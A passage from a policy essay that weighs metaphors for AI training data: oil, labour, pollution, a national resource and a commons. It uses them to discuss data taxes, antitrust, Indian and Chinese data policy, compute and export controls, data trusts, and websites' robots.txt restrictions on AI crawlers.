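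A count of users works poorly for AI, because a model learns from many people who have never used it. Vincent (2026), one of the group's researchers, has proposed a tax that assumes some share of the profit from any highly capable model came from data the public created. With a share of 50%, a system earning $10 billion would have a taxable base of $5 billion. If the company could prove that half the data behind the model's abilities was licensed or otherwise fairly acquired, the base would fall to $2.5 billion. To prove this, the company would need records of where the data came from and experiments showing which data mattered. Vincent concedes that this attribution will always be imperfect, because chips and algorithms also contribute.

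### A better argument for consumer ownership

The most developed economic case for letting people own their data depends on data being unlike oil. Jones and Tonetti model data as a by-product of consumption that helps firms make better products. Many firms can use the same data at once, so if ten firms each share one batch, every firm can use all ten.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review of data law and economics, describes the three arrangements in the model. If firms own the data, they hoard it for fear of competitors. If consumers own it, they weigh each payment against the loss of privacy and can sell the same data to many firms, so the outcome is close to the best possible. If the government bans sales to protect privacy, people can end up worse off than under either kind of ownership. Tonetti told the American Economic Association that such a law protects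 privacy "in a really costly way".

The model partly supports the landowner's conclusion, because consumers who owned data would let more firms use it. Owners of oil, by contrast, need payment because they give up something scarce.

That result assumes that selling data is cheap and easy. India's data protection law gives people control through consent, which could in principle work as a licence granted to many firms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that in practice it does not, because of how people behave when a company asks for consent. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre at Utah State University, objects that the conclusion also depends on how Jones and Tonetti define data and rivalry. For example, two traders can read the same stock tip, but it is worth less to each once the other has it.

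Consumer ownership of data works less well in a competing model by Wei, Xie and Zhang (2021). *Endogenous Growth Under Multiple Uses of Data* assumes that people bear the whole loss of privacy when they share data, while much of the benefit goes to others through discoveries that the data makes possible. Firms with market power also pay too little for data. People therefore supply less of it than would be best for growth, and Wei, Xie and Zhang see more promise in subsidies and intervention in the data market. Both models measure success by consumption, growth and privacy, and neither accounts for the possibility that more data might help someone build a dangerous system.

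### The Standard Oil comparison

In 1911 the US Supreme Court ordered the breakup of John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil. Futurism (2017) recalled this precedent in its report on The Economist's argument. Applied to data, the reasoning is that a company can shut out competitors if it controls something they need, and a few companies control most of the valuable data, so governments should restrain them.

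The Economist argued that data gives the tech giants a "God's eye view" of the market, which lets them spot a rising product early and copy it or buy its maker. Many people see Facebook's $22 billion purchase of WhatsApp, which had fewer than 60 employees, as an example. ITIF replies that having a lot of data rarely keeps competitors out, and points to MySpace, which started collecting data several years before Facebook but lost to a better product. The example is fair but limited, because MySpace never had the view of the whole market that The Economist described.

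Because data can be copied, antitrust remedies for data differ from those for oil. When a court breaks up an oil company, the successors divide the wells and refineries, but each successor to a data company can keep a complete copy of the data unless the court forbids it. A court can also order a company to share data that the company itself keeps. ITIF accepts such orders where a company withholds data only to reduce competition, and points out that the same order would be absurd for oil. In 2025 the judge in the US government's search case against Google declined to make the company sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share some search data with competitors.

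Melamed finds it unsurprising, given the oil analogy, that so much data policy has focused on competition law. But the analogy probably did not have a large effect, because the main US antitrust statute dates from 1890 and the government sued Microsoft under it in 1998, eight years before Humby's speech. Existing law would probably have produced the cases against technology companies anyway, and the idea of ordering a company to share data does not come from the oil industry. The metaphor may still have helped win public support for the cases.

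Standard Oil's power also came more from refining and transporting oil than from owning crude. At its height it refined about 90% of American oil, while others drilled most of the wells. AI's closest equivalent to a refinery is a data centre full of chips, so if the comparison holds, control of compute should be at least as much of a concern as control of data.

### Data as labour

Because people produce data by what they do, some writers compare it to labour instead of oil. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), the economist Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and colleagues argued that companies treat data as capital to collect but should treat it as work that deserves pay. *Data Dignity* therefore proposes collective bargaining, in which people together decide how companies may use their data and negotiate the payment.

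This proposal does well on the influence test because it names labour and borrows a specific institution, the union, which neither privacy law nor antitrust would have led to. However, a union of users would have less leverage than a union of factory workers. A strike stops a factory because the owner cannot reuse last year's labour, whereas a company whose users withheld their data would keep everything it had already collected. Melamed also doubts that Facebook's users, then nearly two billion, will ever form a union. The comparison works best for people whose job is to produce data, such as the people AI developers hire to write sample answers and rate a model's responses, because they can strike like other workers.

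Whether a proposal treats data as oil or labour also affects who gets the money. Sanders writes both that companies have essentially stolen the work of writers, artists and other people, and that AI is built on a public resource. If companies stole the work, the people who made it have the strongest claim to compensation, but if it is a public resource, someone who has never published anything should get as much as a novelist.

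### Spills, pollution and toxic waste

Some writers have also based proposals on the harm oil does. In *The Glass House Effect* (2014), the law professor Dennis Hirsch likened data breaches to oil spills and the gradual loss of privacy to the greenhouse effect. Environmental law had to develop new rules for oil's harms, so he looked to it for ways to deal with the harms of data. Schneier, who later helped propose the AI dividend, called data a "toxic asset" in 2016 and advised companies to keep less of it.

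Omri Ben-Shahar, also a law professor, developed the idea furthest in *Data Pollution* (2019). He argued that privacy law focuses on the person who hands over data and neglects the harm to everyone else. Someone who lets an app read a phone's address book exposes everyone listed in it, none of whom agreed. Consent and contracts cannot deal with harm to outsiders, just as a contract between a factory and its customers does not protect the people downwind. Ben-Shahar therefore considered adapting three tools of environmental law: limits on production, a tax like a carbon tax, and liability for emissions.

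A data tax modelled on a pollution tax has a different aim from a royalty. A government sets a royalty to capture the value of the resource, so it loses money if companies extract less. It sets a pollution tax to match the harm, and the tax has succeeded if companies respond by collecting less data. A dividend may work against that aim, because people who are paid for every extra record have a reason to want more collection.

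Ben-Shahar took his tools so directly from environmental law that the metaphor clearly shaped his proposals. It is less likely to explain the rules that governments have adopted. California has required companies to tell people about data breaches since 2003, long before Hirsch's article. The comparison also has limits as a guide, because crews can clean up much of an oil spill and the rest breaks down, but leaked data can circulate indefinitely. Data often benefits outsiders as well. The World Economic Forum's *You may have heard data is the new oil. It's not* describes how researchers reused data from a trial of heart drugs and found that a drug also destroyed a protein linked to nearly half of all cancers.

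### Ownership as a restraint on advanced AI

Paying people for data would raise AI developers' costs without limiting what they can build, and the largest companies could most easily afford to pay. Data ownership would restrain developers only if it included the right to refuse use of the data and owners exercised that right.

One person's refusal to supply general text for training would hardly matter. Someone who had published a million words would have supplied less than one part in eleven million of LLaMA 3-70B's training data. Millions of people would have to refuse together, and even that would affect only future training. Developers already hold copies of most public text, and their existing models keep what they learned from it. Courts are still deciding how far copyright lets authors object.

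Synthetic data weakens the right to refuse still further. A developer can have an existing model write new training text, or have it attempt programming problems and keep the solutions that pass an automatic check. Vincent argues that such methods depend heavily on human data and that synthetic data should carry the obligations attached to its sources. That could work for a tax, which can be levied on profits wherever the data came from. It would be much less help to someone who wants to stop the training, because the developer can keep generating material from a model that has already learned from that person's work.

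Refusing to share data is more effective when the data is specialised, few people hold it and nobody has published it. A laboratory with unpublished measurements of how mutations affect a virus could withhold them from every developer, and developers might find it hard to generate a reliable substitute with a model. But the laboratory has this control because it keeps the data secret, and would have it without any new property right.

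Sanders's bill contains a stronger restraint, but it depends on owning the companies. A public commission would vote the fund's shares and could block decisions it considered harmful. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) objects that the government would then profit from the companies' growth, which would give it a reason to remove regulations and promote AI whether or not its use was responsible. The essay cites Norway's wealth fund, whose large holdings in oil companies do not seem to have made those companies greener. Norway's fund usually holds only a few percent of a company, so it has never had the power that a 50% stake would give. But that power would not remove the conflict of interest, which every American who received a dividend would share.

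## Data and chips as national resources

Most states own the oil under their territory, so anyone who takes the comparison between data and oil literally can conclude that a country's data belongs to the nation, even if the people who produced it or the companies that collected it disagree. Former colonies had already made this argument about oil itself. In 1962 the UN General Assembly declared that nations have permanent sovereignty over their natural resources, and within two decades most of the big exporters had taken over fields that foreign companies used to run. Those who extend the argument to data say that American platforms collect records of what Indians or Kenyans buy and say, process them abroad, and sell the results back as advertising and software, much as British mills bought Indian cotton and sold India the cloth.

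Data sovereignty is the claim that a state should have the final say over data about its people or from its territory. Data localisation is a narrower policy that requires companies to keep certain data on servers inside the country. Mild versions require only a local copy, while strict ones forbid the data to leave. Localisation does not guarantee sovereignty. Microsoft stores its European customers' data in Europe, but in June 2025 one of its executives told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee the company would never hand French data to US authorities.

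The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who popularised the term "data colonialism", use it more broadly. They compare collecting data about everyday life to seizing land, and they count both American and Chinese platforms as colonisers. In their view, a local company that tracks its customers does much the same as a foreign one, so moving servers into the country would change little.

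### India's mine of data

In January 2019 Mukesh Ambani, chairman of the Indian conglomerate Reliance Industries, called data the new oil and urged Prime Minister Narendra Modi to act against "data colonisation". Ambani said that Gandhi had led India against political colonisation, and that Indians now had to bring ownership and control of their data back to India. At the same event he announced an online shopping platform that would compete with Amazon and with Flipkart, which Walmart had bought the year before.

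Five weeks later, the Indian government published a draft e-commerce policy entitled "India's Data for India's Development" (Baker McKenzie, 2019). The drafters described a country's data as "a collective resource, a national asset, that the government holds in trust", as quoted in Scroll.in's *Draft e-commerce policy says data is a national asset*. They compared data to a mine or to radio spectrum, the frequencies that mobile networks use, and proposed that the government grant rights to it. The draft would have barred retailers from giving foreign businesses access to Indian data, even with the customer's consent, according to the World Economic Forum's *India wants exclusive rights to the tonnes of data* (2019).

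Governments license mines and spectrum because two companies cannot dig the same coal, or use the same frequency in the same place without interference. Data needs no such allocation because many companies can use the same data at once. The draft was also inconsistent about who owned the data. BloombergQuint's *Draft E-Commerce Policy Says Data Is ‘National Asset’, Restricts Foreign Access* notes that it gave people ownership of the data they generate but also called that data a collective resource. That ownership is worth less if people may not let a foreign company use their data. A legal commentary on Mondaq objected that personal data, unlike coal, belongs to the individual, and recommended strict privacy laws instead. Ranganathan, in *Submission in response to the draft e‑commerce policy*, objected on behalf of the Internet Democracy Project to treating data as something to extract for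 development at all.

The draft is fairly good evidence that the resource metaphor influenced policy, because it compares data to a mine and copies a permit system that suits data badly. But localisation, the requirement to store data in the country, has other origins. India's central bank had ordered payment companies to store Indian payment data in the country in April 2018, and an expert committee had put localisation into a draft privacy bill that July. Indian retailers also stood to gain from any rule that hampered Amazon, regardless of the metaphor.

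The government never adopted the 2019 draft. Later that year it appointed a committee under Infosys co-founder Kris Gopalakrishnan to study non-personal data, such as traffic counts or purchase records with the names removed. The committee argued in 2020 that Indian communities have rights in such data and that companies should have to share some of it. Its first report proposed letting businesses request data from other companies for commercial purposes. After companies objected that this would expose trade secrets, the committee revised its recommendation to limit compulsory sharing to public purposes.

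Compulsory sharing suits data better than a mining permit does, but the proposal to require it did not become law. India's 2023 data protection act covers only personal data and lets it go abroad except to countries the government names. Rules issued in 2025 let the government require the largest data companies to keep specified kinds of personal data in India, so some of the localisation policy survives.

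### China's factor of production

China's leaders had less reason to complain of foreign extraction, because they had kept most of the big American platforms out. In April 2020 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, listed data as a factor of production (an input to making goods and services), alongside land, labour, capital and technology. People who talk of data colonisation tend to ask who took the data, while officials who see it as a factor of production will ask how to price it and get it to whoever can use it best.

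In December 2022 the same two bodies issued guidelines known as the Twenty Data Measures. These set aside who owns data and describe three separate rights: to hold it, to process and use it, and to sell products made from it. Officials call this the "separation of three rights", a phrase they already used for farmland. The village collective owns the land, while a household has the right to farm it and can transfer the right to work it to someone else.

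This is better evidence of borrowing than anything in the Indian draft, although the borrowing is from land rather than oil. Land also fits data better than oil does, because dividing rights of use avoids a dispute over ownership that nobody could settle. But many companies can hold the same records at once, whereas a field has one farmer at a time, so a right to hold data is worth little as property unless the holder can stop others from getting a copy.

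The National Data Administration, which opened in October 2023 under the state planning agency, coordinates this policy. Since January 2024, accounting rules have also let companies record some data as an asset on their balance sheets. The 2020 designation cannot explain China's data localisation rules, which are older. A cybersecurity law that took effect in 2017 already required operators of critical infrastructure to store personal and important data in China.

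### From oil to compute

People have since begun to describe chips in the same way. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, calls compute both "the fuel of the AI revolution" and a strategic asset. In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure AI supply chains. The State Department's Jacob Helberg said at the time that the 20th century ran on oil and steel, while the 21st "runs on compute and the minerals that feed it", as quoted in Evertiq's *US launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026).

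That line is Helberg's and is not in the Pax Silica declaration. The declaration's full text, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, mentions neither oil nor steel. It mentions compute once, as "compute and semiconductors", in a list of supply-chain layers that runs from software to energy. The signatories pledge to reduce "coercive dependencies", work together to protect sensitive technology, and try to give trusted partners access to everything from chips to models.

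The Pax Silica declaration copies none of the oil industry's mechanisms, although a speech about Pax Silica invoked oil, so the metaphor fails the influence test. The declaration sets no production quotas like those of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and requires no emergency reserves like those the International Energy Agency requires of countries that import oil. It also came with no licensing requirements, as Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes. By June 2026, Pax Silica's members included India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

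The oil comparison appeals most to the Gulf states, which have cheap energy, ample capital and a wish to sell something besides oil. In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and the import of 500,000 advanced NVIDIA chips a year, as Egan describes, and Saudi Arabia made deals that included more than $80 billion of investment. At NVIDIA's figure of 40,000 Rubin chips per 100 megawatts, a five-gigawatt campus would hold two million chips. At 40% utilisation, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the old American reporting threshold, in about nine hours.

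A Gulf state owns the oil it exports, but it has to import chips before it can export computing. Its position in computing is closer to Singapore's in oil, since Singapore refines a lot of oil but produces none. The country that controls the supply of chips can stop shipments, which over several years would leave the Gulf state's data centres with ample power but obsolete machines.

### China's draft export controls

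In October 2026 China proposed to restrict the export of AI technology itself. The draft adds 23 AI technologies to a catalogue of technologies that companies cannot export or need a licence to export, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Public consultation closed on 15 November. Exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

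Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes a proposed ban on exporting the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. The ban would go further than data localisation, under which a company that kept such data on Chinese servers could still train a model on it and send the model abroad, along with much of what the data revealed.

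*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, lists three conditions, any one of which would mean that other large models need a licence: training that took at least 10²⁶ FLOP, at least two trillion parameters, or a place among the ten most capable models in the world. The last condition depends on how a model compares with others, so a model that drops to eleventh place may no longer need a licence. Oil has no equivalent, because a barrel of oil doesn't change when another country finds a bigger field.

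China's commerce ministry told reporters that the test for a technology export is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country (state broadcaster 央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers in Jakarta would therefore require a licence, but selling that customer internet access to a model running on servers in China would not.

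The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Companies that want to release new technology as open source would get a permit almost automatically. Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered open releases within a week, according to a state-affiliated account cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

As a result, a closed model would face stricter rules than an open one of the same size. 荣 gives the example of ERNIE 5.0, which has more than two trillion parameters and cannot use the exemption because its weights are not public. Kimi K3 is also above the limit, but its open version is exempt. A government that wanted to hoard AI knowledge, as an oil exporter might hold back crude, would instead restrict open releases first.

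The exemption exists partly because a ban on exporting published weights would not remove them from anyone's computer, whereas an oil exporter that stops pumping soon leaves its customers short. A state that wants to keep AI knowledge at home has to act before publication, and even then its lead shrinks as others catch up. The Chinese ministry plans to take outdated technology off the list, which would make little sense for a resource that kept its value.

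China may still become more restrictive. According to AsiaOne's report, from Reuters, officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is still letting open models leave the country while making clear that it can stop them. Two months before the draft, Webster (2026) judged in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government had not decided how to balance openness against control.

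The idea of national resources probably did little to produce these controls. 荣 calls the listed technologies "national core assets", but the ministry's own explanation is about misuse, such as software that writes and alters malicious code by itself. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) shows that the ministry has revised the catalogue regularly since 2001 and added battery technology in July 2025. 荣 credits the recent case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that made an AI agent, with pushing the new controls forward. Manus moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta, but Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026.

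### Wells, copies and warehouses

A state can nationalise an oil field because the field stays where it is, but data can be copied and held abroad. If India had declared its shoppers' data a national asset in 2019, Amazon would still have had its copies and any models trained on them. Data can also come from more than one country. When someone in Mumbai messages a cousin in Toronto, India and Canada have equally good claims to the conversation, and each can hold a complete copy.

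Data localisation does little to control advanced AI, because general-purpose models learn mostly from text that developers anywhere can copy. A government that keeps hospital records within its borders may protect its patients, but it will hardly slow the training of the next leading model. Data centres are more like oil fields, since the host government can inspect them or cut off their electricity. But if governments regard compute as a national resource, each has a reason to want its own, and inspectors would then have more sites to watch under more jurisdictions.

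Chips also make a poor reserve. Members of the International Energy Agency that import oil must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of their net imports, and crude stored in an underground cavern is still usable years later. Suppose a country stored enough chips for one of today's largest training runs. If the largest runs kept doubling in size about every six months, then after two years those chips would supply about a sixteenth of the compute a leading run needed.

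Stockpiled chips would still be of some use as they aged, because algorithms improve. By Egan's figures, the compute needed for a given ability halves about every eight months, so after two years the same chips could train a model as good as today's best in an eighth of the time. A stockpile therefore preserves the ability to do what is possible now. That may be enough for a country that wants reliable public services, but it is no use to one that wants to lead in AI.

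An embargo on chips also takes effect more slowly than one on oil. A country that loses its oil imports runs short of petrol within months because it burns what it has, while one that loses access to new chips can keep running its old ones and falls behind gradually. For this reason, Chinese companies bought large numbers of chips ahead of American export controls, which gained them time.

### Dependence without the metaphor

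A defender of these policies could argue for them without the oil comparison, by pointing to what suppliers have already done. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it abruptly switched both models off for every customer. A hospital in Nairobi that relied on either model to manage appointments would have lost access that day.

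Egan makes a similar case from older examples. In 2012 the United States used its influence over SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment instructions, to disconnect Iranian banks. Replacing a supplier can also be slow and expensive. The British telecoms company BT expected to spend about $646 million over five years removing equipment made by China's Huawei. Egan argues that data centres tie their buyers down even more than software does, and wants American companies to build them abroad before Chinese companies can. Egan uses the SWIFT example to show the benefits of American leadership, but a government deciding whose chips to rent could reasonably take it as a warning about both the United States and China.

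This is a better argument than the one about extraction, and it leads to different policies, none of which require the state to own its citizens' data. A dependent country needs its services to keep running if a foreign supplier cuts it off. It could buy from suppliers in rival countries, or keep a downloaded open-weight model ready on its own machines. Localisation might help a little, since a replacement service would need access to the hospital's records.

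Most countries could not afford complete independence. Even the United States relies on TSMC and ASML for its best chips. A country that builds its own data centre no longer depends on a foreign cloud company from day to day, but it will still need someone else's permission to buy the next generation of chips.

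## Data as a commons: shared access, trusts and enclosure

People who call data a commons care less about ownership than about who may use the data and on what terms. Those who compare data to oil or call it a national asset agree that somebody should own it, though they disagree about who the owner should be.

A commons is a resource that a defined community shares under rules that it makes and enforces. A village pasture is a commons if only villagers may graze cows there and they decide together how many. Under open access, anyone can take as much as they like, as whalers once did on the high seas. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it, like a lighthouse beam, whatever rules people make about it. The public domain is the legal category for works without copyright, such as Jane Austen's novels.

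Writers on AI use the word "commons" more loosely. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) describes the knowledge commons as information and culture available to everyone, including much online journalism. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Aldana and De Angelis, 2025) limits the digital commons to material in the public domain or under a free licence. Most of this material is closer to open access, because no community had made rules for most of the web. Calling it a commons can misleadingly suggest that AI companies broke such rules.

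### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a pasture will ruin it. Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and an extra cow earns its owner $100 but does $200 of damage to the grass. The herders bear the damage equally, so the owner's share is $20. The owner comes out $80 ahead, while the group is $100 worse off. Every herder faces the same choice, so the herd grows until the grass is gone. Hardin concluded that only private ownership or government coercion could prevent this.

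Elinor Ostrom replied in 1990 that Hardin had described open access, and that many real communities had managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each household send only as many cows to the mountain pasture as it could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily check this, and the official who fined offenders kept half the money. Ostrom found eight features that long-lasting commons tend to share, which *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* applies to AI:

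1. It is clear what the resource is and who may use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions and link what people take to what they contribute.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and increase with the seriousness of the offence.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government accepts the users' right to organise.
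8. Large systems have several layers of organisation, as when each canal has its own committee within a river basin.

Text, unlike grass, is not used up when people use it, but in 2007 Charlotte Hess and Ostrom argued that knowledge can still be a commons because the labour and equipment that maintain it are limited. For example, Wikipedia's servers can handle only so many requests, and its volunteers can undo only so much vandalism.

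Wikipedia's editing system has most of the features Ostrom described. Editors make the rules, check each other's changes and usually warn people before blocking them. But these rules govern what goes into the encyclopedia, and almost anyone can copy text from it. Wikipedia is therefore a commons for its editors but close to open access for its readers. This mattered little until companies began using the text to build AI systems that answer the same questions as the encyclopedia.

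The other influential idea is enclosure. English landowners fenced off land that villagers had used in common, and in 2003 the law professor James Boyle described the expansion of intellectual property as a second enclosure movement. Boyle also sat on the first board of Creative Commons, a non-profit founded in 2001 whose licences let authors give everyone permission in advance to copy their work. Some of the people who made the enclosure argument also built the remedy, which is good evidence that the metaphor shaped an institution, although the legal mechanism is an ordinary copyright licence.

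### Trusts, cooperatives and donated data

Several proposed institutions would give data the community and rules that the open web lacks. In a data trust, a trustee controls pooled data and has a legal duty to put the interests of the people the data describes first. For example, patients could let a trustee negotiate with drug companies over their records. In a data cooperative, members own the organization and elect its managers, as they do in a credit union. Both proposals take their mechanisms from trust law and banking rather than from the management of common pastures.

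The European Union's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, put a related idea into law. It created a category of "data altruism organisations" that collect donated data for purposes such as medical research. One of the first, a Barcelona non-profit called DATALOG, handles data about cities, according to the Spanish government's open-data site (datos.gob.es, 2026).

Residents and companies contribute data through DATALOG's consent service. Their consent must be explicit and specific, and they can withdraw it. By law, donors may receive compensation for their costs but no other reward, according to the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation's *Data Altruism Organisations*.

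DATALOG decides how to use the data, within the purposes donors agreed to. It must publish its policies and stay free of commercial influence, but the law gives donors no vote. Researchers can experiment with synthetic or anonymised data, or work with real data in a protected environment from which nobody can extract it. CMS's *The DGA is expected to spur on data altruism*, a law firm's guide, adds that data altruism organisations must record who had access, when and for what purpose, and report on their activities every year.

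A national authority enforces the rules. If it finds a breach, it gives the organisation 30 days to respond and can order an end to the breach, as CMS Law-Now's *The DGA is expected to spur on data altruism* (2024) explains. An organisation that still does not comply loses its official label and its place in the register. Losing the label would hurt a charity that relies on it to attract donors, but registration is voluntary, so this penalty does not affect organisations that never applied.

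Few organisations have applied. MLex's *Data-altruism rulebook dropped by EU Commission due to low uptake* (2025) reports that only one had registered by May 2025 and that the Commission abandoned its plan for a detailed rulebook. The same law regulates data intermediaries, neutral go-betweens for people and companies that share data. In November 2025 the Commission reported that 27 intermediaries had registered, although it had expected 100 to 150. Registrations were low partly because many member states were slow to appoint an authority to register with. But respondents to a public consultation named administrative or legal complexity as the biggest obstacle to altruistic sharing, followed by low trust and a lack of sustainable funding.

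The Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) would repeal the Data Governance Act and move a lighter version of it into another law. It would drop the registration requirement for intermediaries and the standard consent form for data donors. In *Improvements needed on the Data Acquis-related parts of the Digital Omnibus* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, criticises the reform for weakening safeguards.

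Public training sets have had far more users and far less governance. Common Crawl, a non-profit, has archived hundreds of billions of web pages since 2008 and lets anyone download them. Filtered versions made up more than 80% of the training text for GPT-3 and Meta's first Llama model. The people who wrote those pages had no say in who used them, apart from any instructions for crawlers on their websites.

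The Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text released in 2025, shows that developers can collect text more carefully. Its creators used it to train small models that performed about as well as similar models trained on ordinary web text, but the leading developers train on much more text than it contains.

### Websites withdraw consent

A crawler is a program that visits and copies web pages. Websites can tell crawlers which pages to avoid in a file called robots.txt, but crawlers can ignore it. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) used archived copies of these files to measure how much training text came from sites that later objected.

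"Consent in Crisis" examined about 14,000 web domains behind three public training sets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Around 4,000 were the domains that supplied the most text, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. For each domain, the study collected monthly copies of robots.txt and the terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. It counted a domain's text as restricted if its robots.txt completely barred at least one of seven organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Internet Archive.

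Between mid-2023 and April 2024, the share of restricted text in the three sets rose from about 1% to between 5 and 7%. Among the largest sources it rose from under 3% to between 20 and 33%, depending on the set. News sites changed most. Nearly 45% of the text from large news sources was restricted, up from 3% a year earlier. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4, but most crawlers don't read them, and the terms often contradicted the same site's robots.txt.

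These numbers overstate how much of the web had closed to any one developer. Among the largest sources in C4, sites that barred OpenAI supplied 25.9% of the text, while those that barred Meta supplied only 4.1%, perhaps because fewer website owners had heard of Meta's crawler.

Longpre and colleagues predicted that restrictions would keep spreading. Later researchers have mostly counted websites instead of the text those sites supply, so their figures do not test the prediction directly. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 10.6% of the million most visited sites and 25.2% of the top thousand blocked OpenAI's training crawler in September 2025. Among news outlets, 55% of those with a good record for accuracy blocked it, compared with less than 4% of those with a poor record.

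In November 2026, AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) put the share at 16.8% among the top 10,000 sites, counting only those whose robots.txt it could read. It had first published 25.2% because it treated 715 sites that refused access to the file as blocking all crawlers. Under the technical standard, a refusal means no restriction, but some of those sites were probably turning away all unknown bots. Still, the rush of 2023 and 2024 seems to have slowed. Most sites have not recorded an objection, and *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) notes that a small but growing number explicitly invite AI crawlers.

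It is less clear how often crawlers obey these instructions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two 2025 studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed them. Macpherson and Tumadóttir cite a report that 30% of all scraping violates them, from TollBit, a company that sells publishers a way to charge bots. Both findings may still be true, because many scrapers belong to less careful companies or hide who they are. Some companies also claim an exemption, such as OpenAI, which says robots.txt may not apply when ChatGPT opens a page at a user's request (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*).

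### Does scraping use anything up?

Crawlers don't use up the pages they copy, but they can overload the sites that host them. In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that bots made about 35% of its page views but caused 65% of its most expensive traffic, because they request obscure pages that the site does not keep ready to serve. A website can deal with this congestion by slowing bots down or charging for bulk access.

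Scraping may do more lasting damage by giving people less reason to contribute. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) models a web in which visits fund content, for instance through advertising. An AI search engine uses publishers' pages to answer questions itself, so fewer people visit those pages. The best publishers can sell subscriptions or licences instead, so they leave the open web first and its quality falls. Hardin's arithmetic applies here too, because a company that answers a question itself keeps the whole benefit, while everyone who relies on the open web shares the loss.

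There is some evidence for each step. *When Search Eats the Web* cites an estimate that Google's AI summaries reduced visits to the affected Wikipedia articles by about 15%. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about a quarter compared with similar sites, according to the economist Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. But some of the lost questions may have been easy ones that nobody enjoyed answering. *When Search Eats the Web* also mentions a rival model in which overall quality can rise as AI takes over the easy tasks.

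Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for a decline in the training data itself, using FineWeb, a cleaned-up version of Common Crawl. The share of its text from news sources with a good accuracy record fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 one, but the share that an automatic grader rated as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

Withholding training data does little to keep visitors from turning to chatbots, which often answer questions by searching the web at that moment. Websites could block the search crawlers too, but AnswerIndex found that only 6.7% of top sites blocked OpenAI's, presumably because the others still hope it will send them visitors. Blocking may also reduce traffic. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) cites a comparison by Zhao and Berman in which large news publishers that blocked AI crawlers had less traffic than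 those that did not.

### From signals to contracts

*Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (2023) proposed early on that AI companies should give something back, for example by contributing high-quality data of their own. Ostrom's second feature, the link between taking and contributing, is the obvious precedent. Creative Commons tried to put the idea into practice in 2025 with CC Signals, a set of standard labels that people sharing a work could use to tell AI developers what they wanted in return. The scheme relied on developers following a shared norm, as people mostly do when they credit a photographer.

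People whom Creative Commons consulted did not believe developers would follow its signals. *Update on CC Signals* (2026) accepts their view that signals without enforcement do little to change who holds power. Creative Commons could not simply add conditions to its licences either, because the licences cover only what copyright covers, and in many places copyright allows AI training whatever the licence says.

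CC Signals is becoming a standard contract for organisations that offer bulk access to a collection, such as a museum that lets developers download all its images at once. Harris (2026) says in *Advancing CC Signals* that a first public version is due in early 2027. The Wikimedia Foundation and Cambridge University Press were among the organisations that helped refine it.

A contract is enforceable only against those who sign it. A developer who dislikes the museum's terms can copy the same pages one by one or get them from someone who already has them. The museum can still sell the convenience of a complete, tidy and up-to-date copy, which may be worth paying for, especially if the alternative is a slow crawl that the museum's servers keep interrupting.

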